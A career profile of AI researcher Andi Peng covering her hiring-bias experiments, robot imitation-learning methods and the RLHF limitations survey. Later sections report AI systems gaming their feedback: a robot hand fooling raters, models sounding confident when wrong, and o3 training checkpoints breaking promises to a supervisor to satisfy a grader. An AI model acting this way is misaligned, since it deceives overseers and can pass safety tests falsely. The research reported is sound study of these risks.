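# Andi Peng's career: Microsoft Research, MIT, Anthropic and humans&amp;

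## Early career and the hiring studies at Microsoft Research

Andi Peng is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how people and AI systems make decisions together, and how machines learn what people want from them. She studied at Yale, joined Microsoft Research through its 2018 AI Residency programme, and began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2020, where she started working on robots. According to her website, she received her MIT master's degree in February 2023 and joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2024. In 2025 she co-founded another AI company, humans&. Forerunner Ventures, an investor, lists her as a founder alongside Eric Zelikman and Noah Goodman in its profile *humans&*. She left the company on 29 July 2026.

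Most of this work concerns where a person's judgement enters a machine's behaviour. In a *human-in-the-loop* design, a person's input shapes what a system learns or decides, whether in training or in use. A recruiter who picks from an algorithm's shortlist is in the loop, and so is someone who corrects a robot halfway through a task. This is the only term needed for the hiring studies, but the robot research at MIT involves three more. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent such as a robot chooses an action from what it observes. A *reward function* scores behaviour and represents the agent's goal. For example, a robot clearing a table might gain a point for each cup it puts away and lose five for each cup it breaks. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of someone doing a task correctly, from which a policy can learn by imitation.

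In an interview that Microsoft published six weeks into her residency, Peng said that she had taken a BS in cognitive science and a BA in global affairs at Yale. She connected the two through the question of how people and institutions decide under risk and uncertainty. She had then worked as a security engineer at Facebook, where she saw targeted disinformation, and spent nine months in Washington, DC, working on federal science policy at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and in the White House's science office. The residency was to last a year, though she gave neither its exact dates nor her graduation year. She was to spend most of it with Eric Horvitz, Ece Kamar and Emre Kıcıman on a project about human-AI decision-making. She also wanted to ask how much responsibility researchers bear when others use their facial recognition software to target people, deliberately or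 by accident.

### A balanced list of candidates

The project used hiring as a concrete case. Recruiters were increasingly choosing from lists that software had already filtered, and LinkedIn had begun to re-rank its search results so that the proportion of women on each page matched the proportion among all profiles that fit the search. It was unclear whether such re-ranking changed whom people picked. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tried to separate how many women work in a profession from how a person chooses among the candidates in front of them, because ordinary hiring records mix the two.

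They wrote eight fictional profiles for each of fourteen professions and kept education and experience roughly equal. They then randomly gave each profile a man's or a woman's name and pronouns, so the same orthopaedic surgeon appeared to some participants as Robert Brown and to others as Mary Brown. More than 4,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part. Each saw one list of eight and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend looking for someone in that profession. For every profession, 100 people saw a list that was a quarter women, 100 saw an even list, and 100 saw a list that was three-quarters women. Other groups saw lists that matched the profession's real gender balance, or the balance implied by how news text associates the job with "she" or "he".

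Bias has a narrow statistical meaning here. If gender plays no part, the number of women among four picks from a list with $K$ women follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$\Pr(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{8-K}{4-k}}{\binom{8}{4}}$$

An even list has four women and four men, so $K$ is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four people from the eight, and 36 of them include exactly two women, so about 51 in 100 participants would be expected to pick two women and only one or two to pick four.

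When lists had equal numbers of men and women, choices in ten of the fourteen professions did not differ significantly from an even split. Women make up 3.5% of plumbers and 5.3% of orthopaedic surgeons in the workforce figures that Peng and colleagues used, yet they received 50% and 47% of the recommendations. For jobs like these, the imbalance may come mostly from the pool of candidates, and a balanced list can correct for it, at least in an experiment.

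Women received 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% of those for nannies. Sixteen percent of participants chose four female obstetrician-gynaecologists, compared with the 1.4% expected by chance. Female participants accounted for most of the effect, and changing the make-up of the candidate list never removed it. Peng and colleagues call this a persistent preference.

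They put urologists and dermatologists in the same group, on much weaker evidence. Women received 47% of the recommendations for urologists and 45% for dermatologists, but the figure for orthopaedic surgeons, whom they count among the unbiased cases, is also 47%. The difference between urologists and orthopaedic surgeons is that six participants chose no female urologists, against an expected 1.4. Those six account for 14.6 of the 15.0 points in the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones. The test is unreliable when expected counts are so small (a common rule of thumb is at least five), and with fourteen professions tested, a false positive would not be surprising. The result for obstetrician-gynaecologists does not depend on this, because the average itself moved by ten points.

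The finding that bias fades in participants' first choices has a similar problem. Peng and colleagues suggest that people judge the top candidate on competence and rely on mental shortcuts further down the ranking. The figures for nannies fit this explanation, since women received 58% of all four picks but 53% of first choices. But among obstetrician-gynaecologists, women still received 59% of first choices, almost exactly their share of all four picks. That effect lost statistical significance mainly because counting only one pick per person leaves less data for the test.

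Averages could also conceal disagreement. In some professions with no overall bias, men and women leaned in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

### Adding a model's advice

The 2019 experiment had no working AI recommender. Peng, Nushi and colleagues added one in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), and asked whether a model's accuracy and bias both carry over to the person it advises. Peng also did this work as a Microsoft resident, and the experiments ran in August and September 2019.

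An accurate and even-handed model does not necessarily lead to accurate and even-handed decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply, and that a model correctly recommends 90 from each group. A reviewer keeps 81 of the 90 men but only 72 of the 90 women, and adds back 4 of the 10 people the model missed in each group. The final list has 85 of the qualified men and 76 of the qualified women. That is 80.5% of the qualified candidates, compared with 90% for the model alone, and a nine-point gender gap that the model did not have. The outcome depends on which recommendations the reviewer accepts, and testing the model by itself cannot measure that.

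Participants had to recognise people's occupations from eight real biographies taken from the web, without the opening sentence that names the job. In one version, four biographies were of surgeons and four of physicians, with equal numbers of women and men in each set, and the participant had to pick out the four surgeons. The other versions paired attorneys with paralegals and professors with teachers. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a deep neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that uses which words occur but not their order, or from a random picker. The models often confused the occupations in all three pairs. The screen looked the same whichever model made the recommendations, and participants were told that they could ignore the advice. The released data contain 38,400 individual judgements.

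Accuracy here is the true positive rate, the share of real surgeons (or paralegals, and so on) who were among the four picks. Bias is the rate for women minus the rate for men, so a positive number favours women. The results for two of the six occupations show the main patterns. An asterisk marks a gap statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Who decides | Surgeons: accuracy | Surgeons: gap | Paralegals: accuracy | Paralegals: gap |
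|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.60 | +0.09* |
| Neural network alone | 0.89 | −0.07* | 0.87 | +0.11* |
| People with neural network | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| Bag-of-words alone | 0.82 | −0.16* | 0.78 | +0.23* |
| People with bag-of-words | 0.74 | −0.16* | 0.70 | +0.15* |
| People with random advice | 0.61 | −0.13* | 0.56 | +0.07 |

Advice from either trained model made people more accurate in all six occupations, and random advice did not significantly reduce their accuracy. But people advised by a model were always less accurate than the model alone. People scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on their own and between 0.61 and 0.70 with the neural network's advice, while the network alone scored between 0.79 and 0.89. The more accurate model did not always help people more. For surgeons, the neural network alone scored seven points higher than the bag-of-words model,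 but people scored six points lower with the network's advice than with the bag-of-words model's.

The results on bias are harder to interpret, and stranger than the published account suggests. With the neural network's help, people showed no significant gender gap in any occupation, while with the bag-of-words model they favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons. Peng and colleagues describe the neural network as unbiased and credit it with reducing human bias, but their own figures show significant gaps for the network alone on paralegals, physicians and surgeons.

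Their claim that the bag-of-words model induced bias against female surgeons also looks doubtful. People who received random advice, shown in the last row of the table, had a gap of 0.13, nearly as large as the 0.16 with bag-of-words, even though random advice has no gender bias to pass on. The paralegal result is better evidence, since the gap widened from 0.09 to 0.15 with bag-of-words but was 0.07 with random advice. Even so, finding a significant gap in one condition and not in another does not establish that the two conditions differ.

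The models differed most clearly in how often people followed their mistakes. When the bag-of-words model was wrong, people went along with it between 70% and 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. For the neural network the range was 50% to 66%, about the same as for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust a word-based model more because they find it easier to understand. But it is not obvious how participants could have come to understand it, since they saw only one list of eight biographies, with a label beside each and no explanation or confidence score. Perhaps a model that counts words goes wrong on biographies whose wording also misleads people. Peng and colleagues found that people working alone agreed with both models about equally often, but that comparison pools right and wrong answers, so it cannot settle which explanation is correct.

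They would rather people reflect on their choices and explicitly justify them wherever bias is a risk, and they stop short of recommending opaque models as a cure.

### From crowdworkers to recruiters

These experiments randomly assigned each profile to Robert or Mary, so a difference in how often people chose it can only come from gender or chance. The experiments cannot show how large any bias is among professional recruiters, who know the job, answer to an employer and usually interview people before deciding. The 2019 instructions also complicate the results, because recommending an obstetrician-gynaecologist to a friend is closer to choosing a doctor than to hiring one. Many participants explained that their friend would prefer a woman, a reason that a hospital's hiring committee would have to treat differently. In the 2022 study, participants guessed people's occupations rather than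 judging how well they would do the job.

The more recent *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied racial bias in human-AI hiring decisions in an experiment with 528 people. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a fifth candidate who lacked the qualifications for the job. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the advice was severely biased, they selected the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. They deferred to the AI more than Peng's participants did to wrong answers from any model. However, Peng's participants judged biographies that had a correct occupation, while a choice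 among several qualified applicants may offer no clear mistake to catch.

Evidence from working recruiters is more hopeful. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which cites the 2019 study, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They divided the chance that a woman in the CV database reaches the candidate list by the chance that a man does, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the algorithm's top recommendations, 0.813 for candidates contacted by recruiters who searched without the recommendations, and 0.854 for candidates contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations first.

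Recruiters chose when to consult the algorithm, often based on the difficulty or industry of the job, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may partly reflect different vacancies. It is safer to compare scores only within the jobs where they consulted it. On those jobs, the algorithm's top picks scored 0.710 and the candidates recruiters contacted scored 0.854, so human review seems to have narrowed the gender gap. But Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could not react to a Robert or a Mary as Peng's participants did. The Danish figures therefore support her broader point that one cannot infer the joint outcome from the model alone, but they do not test the persistent preferences she found in 2019.

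Peng gave a talk on the second hiring study at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in February 2022, when she had been at MIT for more than a year. Her other listed publications include a paper on human-machine collaboration for land-cover mapping, which classifies what covers the ground, and a comment on making greenhouse-gas accounting reliable, which *Nature* published in July 2022. She also lists work on terrorism, judicial decisions and the feasibility of a Hyperloop vehicle.

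## Research at MIT on teaching robots what people want

Peng started her doctorate under Pulkit Agrawal, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. By February 2023 she had a second adviser, Julie Shah, who directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group. MIT's archive lists both on her master's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (2023). She passed her qualifying exams in November 2023. It is unclear whether she has finished the doctorate. A mentor page online in December 2025 at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, still described her as a PhD student, but it also listed her at Anthropic, so it may have been out of date. During her studies she interned at Facebook's research lab FAIR, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the Boston Dynamics AI Institute.

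Peng's thesis describes the problem behind most of her robot research. A robot may learn to rely on features of a task other than the ones its user cares about, which Peng calls representation misalignment. The mismatch often appears only under *distribution shift*, when the situations in use differ from those in training. In ASME's *How to Talk Robot*, Peng said that distribution shift affects both of the usual ways to teach a robot, demonstrations and rewards.

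### Repairing a robot with one demonstration

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a home robot that the factory trained to fetch mugs using only ceramic and metal ones. When its owner tells it to get a glass mug, it crashes into the coffee table.

The owner could record dozens of new demonstrations, but that would be tedious. Data augmentation is less work. It takes one demonstration, changes something in the images that doesn't matter to the task, and keeps the actions the same. But the designers don't know in advance what doesn't matter. One owner may think of a glass mug as a mug like any other, while another may think of it as a cup, so for that owner the material is part of what "get my mug" means.

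The method therefore begins with the owner, who reports the failure and demonstrates the task once. The system then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the original policy act as the owner did. It edits features of the image, such as the mug's material or the objects around it, and runs the policy in each edited scene. Suppose that the policy's actions match the owner's once the mug is ceramic. The run with the ceramic mug is then a *counterfactual*, an example of what would have worked. Formally, the search solves

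$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(s)_i^j\neq\Phi(s^{\mathrm{cf}})_i^j\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a_t^{\mathrm{cf}}-a_t^{h}|<\epsilon\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the edit, $\Phi(s)$ describes the original scene as a list of objects $i$ and their features $j$, and $s^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the edited scene. The sum is the number of features changed. The constraint keeps the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^{\mathrm{cf}}$, within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the owner's action, $a_t^h$. The search only runs the policy and compares actions, so it works without access to the training data or the network's internals.

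The owner now sees the crash alongside the successful run with the ceramic mug, and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the system makes copies of the owner's demonstration, showing the mug in every material it can render, and fine-tunes the policy (trains it further) on the copies. If it should, the system fine-tunes the policy on only the original demonstration. The cycle repeats until the owner stops reporting failures.

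In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng said, "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs." The number of demonstrations a person is spared depends on how many variants the system can produce. The most complex simulator that she and her colleagues used had objects in 81 colours, so one demonstration could become 81 if colour was irrelevant.

### How well people diagnosed the failures

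The experiments used three simulators. In the first, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In the second, it had to pick up a key and unlock a door before reaching the goal. In the third, called VIMA, a robot arm placed one object on another. Peng and colleagues caused failures by changing an object's colour or shape, adding a distracting object, or changing something outside the list of features, such as an object's location.

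A pilot study with five people showed why users might need help. Without counterfactuals, none did better than chance at picking out the features that mattered to a task. Two included too many because they were unsure what would affect the robot, and the other three included too few. For the task "put the object on the blue pan", for instance, those three chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything but a pan.

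The main study collected 240 responses from 20 participants on twelve tasks. In all three simulators, people identified the changed feature significantly more often with a counterfactual than with the failure alone (p < 0.001), and the gain was largest in VIMA, which had the most features to choose from. The improvement is partly due to the test's design, because the counterfactual differs from the failed scene in exactly the feature people had to name, and "none" was the correct answer when the search found no counterfactual.

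The design also leaves some doubt about the size of the gain. Peng and colleagues call it a between-subjects study, in which different people see different conditions, but they describe showing participants the failure, asking for a diagnosis, and then repeating the questions with a counterfactual. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

Whether people can tell when a change matters is a better test of what they add. Some tasks had goals that mentioned the changed feature, such as "go to the blue object", and in those cases people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. The 21% error rate is fairly serious for this method, because when a user wrongly calls a feature irrelevant, the system generates many demonstrations that train the robot to ignore it.

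For the fine-tuning tests, Peng and colleagues compared four levels of feedback: none, with features varied at random; feedback as accurate as people's guesses from the failure alone; feedback as accurate as their answers with counterfactuals; and perfect feedback. More accurate feedback produced better policies from the same demonstration. However, the tests used only the accuracy rate of participants' answers. The system varied the correct feature as often as people had named it, and a random one otherwise. A program also supplied the "user's" demonstrations, so nobody went through the whole process from a failed robot to a repaired one.

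The method also needs a list of features that might change and an image editor that can alter each of them. The search tried every possible edit and used privileged information about the order of the objects, neither of which would be practical in a cluttered kitchen. Users could accept one colour or all colours, but they could not accept blue and green while rejecting red.

### Using a language model to choose the features

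Much of what the mug's owner had to supply is common knowledge. Most people would agree that a mug's material rarely matters when fetching it, and a language model can often make the same judgement. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to make this judgement before training, so that the robot would not have to fail first.

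GPT-4's job was to build a *state abstraction*, a simplified description of a situation that keeps only the features that matter for the task. The system first turns the camera image into a list of named objects. GPT-4 then reads the user's instruction and answers yes or no for each type of object and each colour. Finally, the system produces a mask, an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are ones and everything else is zero. The policy learns by imitation from these masks, minimising

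$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \pi\big(\hat f(s,\ell)\big)-a\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction, $\hat f$ the function that produces the mask, $\pi$ the policy and $a$ the demonstrated action. The policy never receives the instruction itself. If GPT-4 counts all mugs as relevant, a glass mug and a ceramic mug of the same shape look identical in the mask, and the policy cannot learn to depend on the material.

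Peng and colleagues tested this in VIMA on thirteen scenarios, including "something to drink water out of" and "a consonant with a warm color". They trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each on 20 scenes. However many demonstrations they used, policies that used selected features succeeded more often than ordinary imitation learning. They also beat imitation learning that was given the outlines of all the objects, which suggests that the gain came from choosing among the objects. When objects changed colour or a distractor appeared at test time, policies that used the masks did better than imitation learning with noise added to the demonstrations to make it more robust.

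GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of the 18 people who selected features by hand. Participants finished significantly faster when they corrected GPT-4's list than when they wrote their own (p < 0.001), but their corrections made little difference to the robot's performance. Perhaps the list needed little correction, or people left some mistakes uncorrected, as they did with the models' advice in Peng's hiring experiments.

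The simulator made the task easier than it would be in a home because it gave the system the exact outline and name of every object. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using one demonstration of bringing someone fruit and one of throwing away a drink. They report that it completed both tasks consistently and that most failures occurred when the captioning software could not name an object it had detected. This points to a more general limit, which is that software must be able to pick a feature out of an image and a person or model must be able to put it into words. Relative position, for example, is harder to express this way than colour.

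### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

A robot can't learn from common knowledge that its owner thinks of the glass mug as a cup. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for such preferences in the user's demonstrations. In one of their examples, a user shows a robot how to throw away a can, walking the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but steering it around a drill. The instruction mentions neither object, so the earlier method would mask out both and the detour would look arbitrary.

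The new method searches for pairs of demonstrations like these, in which the paths differ by more than a set distance although the masks are the same. It gives GPT-4 a list of what the two scenes have in common and what differs, and asks which preferences might explain the change. GPT-4 replies with several candidates and a confidence score for each, and the scores add up to one. The system measures how spread out they are by their entropy,

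$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the score of candidate $i$. If $H$ is below 1, the system adopts the top candidate, such as "avoid electronics", and GPT-4 uses it to choose the relevant features. Otherwise the system asks the user. With natural logarithms, two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, low enough to go ahead. Four equally likely candidates give about 1.39, so the system would ask.

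The method depends on whether those scores are meaningful, since GPT-4 generates them in response to a prompt. Peng and colleagues found significantly higher entropy for personal preferences, such as someone's favourite food, than for widely shared ones, such as avoiding a hot stove. But they chose the threshold of 1 after seeing those results, and this difference does not show that GPT-4 is right nine times out of ten when it gives a score of 0.9.

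Simulated tests covered nine shared preferences, including picking only ripe tomatoes and keeping away from sharp objects. Each policy learned from 20 demonstrations and was tested in five scenes. The new method generally did better than both the earlier one and plain imitation learning, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Peng and colleagues say more trials may be needed.

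The results for personal preferences were clearer. Twelve participants found stating a preference in words much less effortful and frustrating than correcting a list of features, which Peng and colleagues concede is unsurprising. Policies that used those stated preferences also outperformed ones that relied on GPT-4's best guess. A demonstration of avoiding a drill was enough for the Spot robot to avoid a laptop later.

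The query to GPT-4 included only the fact that the user's path had changed, not how it had changed, so a user who stayed far from the stove and one who barely avoided it would produce the same query. The method also could not revise its estimate of a preference over repeated interactions, which a household robot would presumably need to do.

### Asking why as well as which

Developers can also learn what people want by asking them to choose the better of two options, which is often easier than collecting demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people would prefer, and then train another system to score well on it. But a choice between two options reveals little about why the person made it.

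Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for the reason too. People compare two options overall, then compare them feature by feature, and also describe in words what mattered. The method assumes that an option's total reward is a weighted sum of rewards for its features. It converts the rewards of two options, $R(a_1)$ and $R(a_2)$, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

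$$P(a_1\succ a_2)=\frac{e^{R(a_1)}}{e^{R(a_1)}+e^{R(a_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit people's choices. The same formula applies to each feature separately, and in the experiments the two kinds of comparison counted equally.

The word "pragmatic" refers to what people imply by leaving something out. Suppose someone prefers a light, blue mug to a heavy, white one and says the colour decided it. The method treats weight as irrelevant, swaps the two weights, and adds a training example in which a heavy, blue mug is preferred to a light, white one. With six features of which only one matters, a single answer can yield up to 32 comparisons, counting the original. This can go wrong because people also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. If the person did care about weight, half of those 32 comparisons would still mark the blue mug as preferred even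 though it was now the heavier one.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights. In the mushroom test, which used simulated answers, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary RLHF, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. It also did better on flights, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real people's written descriptions. However, those people were describing randomly generated preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops".

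A study with 36 online participants also could not show how well people explain their own preferences, because the participants calculated how tasty each mushroom was from a scoring rule that the researchers provided. Reward models trained on their answers were still better when the answers included feature comparisons and descriptions.

The evidence that the extra questions took people little effort is weaker. Each of the three groups had twelve participants. People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer and reported more frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in either. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. But the last group did everything the second group did and more, so chance differences between small groups seem at least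 as likely an explanation.

The method also requires that features can be changed independently. It is easy to swap the weights of two mushrooms in a table of numbers, but much harder to swap how toxic two passages of text are without changing anything else about them. Some preferences don't break down into features at all. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounce.

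### Later work on adaptation

More recent research has also tried to adapt robots during deployment without asking people for new demonstrations or feedback. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), an agent predicts the outcome of each of its actions, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the error to adjust a small set of numbers that represent its beliefs about the environment. The policy takes these numbers as an extra input, while its weights stay fixed.

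This suits changes in the environment's physical properties. A robot could in principle discover that a glass mug is heavier than a ceramic one by lifting it, but lifting it would not show whether its owner considers it a mug. Andreea Bobu, who worked with Peng on the 2023 method and on inferring hidden preferences, is now at MIT and still studies the human side of the problem, including how people and robots can efficiently arrive at a shared representation of a task.

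## The limits of human feedback and the move to Anthropic

While Peng was working on robots at MIT, AI companies were using RLHF to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2023 she and 31 other researchers published a survey of the method's weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). It was meant to set down problems that research and product teams already knew about but had seldom discussed systematically in public. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies were the central writers and organisers, and Peng was one of 25 people who helped to write and plan the paper. The contribution statement doesn't link any of the 25 to particular passages, so the arguments can only be attributed to the group.

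### How RLHF works

To apply RLHF to a chatbot, developers start with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They first collect judgements of its replies, often by showing raters two at a time. They then fit the reward model, which can score replies nobody has rated, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model, which is now the policy. In the usual version, this last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

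$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where $y$ is a reply from the policy, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for it, and $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without such a penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score highly.

### Problems at each step

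Casper and colleagues sort the problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also label each one tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. For instance, they count raters' careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody expects to eliminate them.

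The problems with feedback show most clearly that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, presumably because raters could be given a better view. But they class it as fundamental that a language model can win approval by sounding confident when it is wrong. The two problems arise in much the same way but differ in how hard it would be to give raters the missing information, which may be very hard when the work is difficult. In another study they cite, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

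They also argue that the choice of raters can introduce biases that models then amplify during training, and cite Peng's two hiring studies in support. Those studies found that men and women sometimes favoured different candidates, but Peng never trained a model on the participants' choices, so the studies can't show that training amplifies such biases.

A reward model can go wrong even when every judgement is correct, because many different scoring rules fit the same data. If the correct answers in the data also tend to sound confident, the model may learn to reward confidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists learning correlations, rather than the causes of people's feedback, as a common failure of current methods. Peng's robots had a similar problem when they learned to depend on a mug's material. Anca Dragan, an adviser on the 2023 survey, connects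 such problems in robots to large models in *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*. She blames the failures of large models' reward models partly on confounding variables that are easier to learn than what people value.

The policy can pursue the wrong goal in use even if all its training rewards were correct, because conditions in use may differ from those in training. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which is sometimes an improvement. For example, a model that has 90% confidence in an answer should output "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times and "no" once. But if someone asks for a hundred stories about surgeons, the stories should not all feature the most highly rated kind of surgeon.

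### What happens to a minority of raters

In three large projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Developers nonetheless usually fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. The usual formula for a rater's choice between replies A and B is the one from Peng's work on feature preferences, which simplifies to

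$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A. If $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability of choosing A, training minimises $-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=0.6$. Solving the formula for the gap gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

The reward gap of 0.41 still reflects the 60–40 split, but the disagreement disappears when the policy is optimised to maximise reward. A policy that gives A with probability $q$ earns an average reward of $r(B)+0.41q$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Everyone then gets A every time, including the 40% who preferred B. A majority of 51% would have led to the same policy.

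The penalty for moving away from the original model softens this. With the most common choice of $D$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the original model gave A and B equally often, the new policy would give A 60% of the time with a $\beta$ of 1, and about 98% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.1. But the penalty keeps the new policy close to the original model, whatever that model's tendencies were. If the original model had already given A nine times out of ten, the new policy would give A about 93% of the time even with a $\beta$ of 1.

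The 60% figure also doesn't establish that there is a minority at all. It might be that 60% of people always prefer A, or that everyone prefers A 60% of the time. The data look identical unless developers record who made each choice, or something else about the context. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that developers cannot recover a mixture of different people's reward functions from pairwise choices alone.

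Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. In the survey's example, raters always value A at 1. They value B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook what is good about it and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B averages 4 even by the raters' own scores.

Developers can reduce these problems by modelling raters separately or adapting a system to each user, as Peng tried to do for household robots. That works when different people can have different answers, but not when one system has to act for groups who want incompatible things. Casper and colleagues don't think any algorithm can satisfy all of them. They compare the problem to democracy, which people tend to find more acceptable than the alternatives even though it doesn't give everyone what they want either. On this view, developers have to justify how they combine preferences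 as well as how accurately they measure them.

### RLHF as one safeguard among several

Despite these problems, Casper and colleagues don't recommend abandoning RLHF. They note that Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper that popularised it, has described it as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder problems. They object to relying on it alone. Replacing the human raters with AI ones wouldn't be enough either, because someone must first make sure the AI rater has the right values. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

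Casper and colleagues recommend defence in depth, combining measures that fail in different ways. Developers can train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, study its internal workings, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. They should also disclose how they chose their raters and whether they treated disagreement among them as noise. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of problems will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but the second and third add nothing if all three miss the same problems. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards with unrelated failures may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems affect machine learning in general.

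Jérémy Scheurer, who contributed to the 2023 survey, also co-wrote a more recent study that makes this worry more concrete. It examines *reward-seeking*, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way.

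In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. They used documents rather than a line in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the line or recognise it as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

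They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the 9% case, the model followed the grader even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

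The pattern also appeared in harmless coding style choices. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often on average, while their choices between other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. That counts against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The study also covers graders in general, including both reward models built from people's judgements and programs that check whether code works, so the results don't measure a fault specific to RLHF. They do matter for defence in depth, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may pass a safety test for the same reason that it scored well in training. The test would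 then be a much weaker second layer than it appears.

### From robots to AI safety

Peng's move into AI safety overlapped with her work on robots. According to her website, she received a fellowship in February 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. That May she spoke alongside Bill Foster, a US congressman, at a discussion of AI. In July she presented her method for repairing robot policies at ICML, a major machine learning conference, and helped to organise a workshop there on learning from implicit human feedback.

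She also gave an interview there to The Inside View, Michaël Trazzi's podcast about guests' views on existential risk from AI. Trazzi's audio feed includes interviews from that period with other researchers who had papers at the conference, among them Tony Wang, another contributor to the RLHF survey, but none with Peng. Her interview may have been released only as a video, or not at all. The invitation shows that she was taking part in discussions of AI safety, but without a recording or transcript, it isn't clear what she thought about existential risk.

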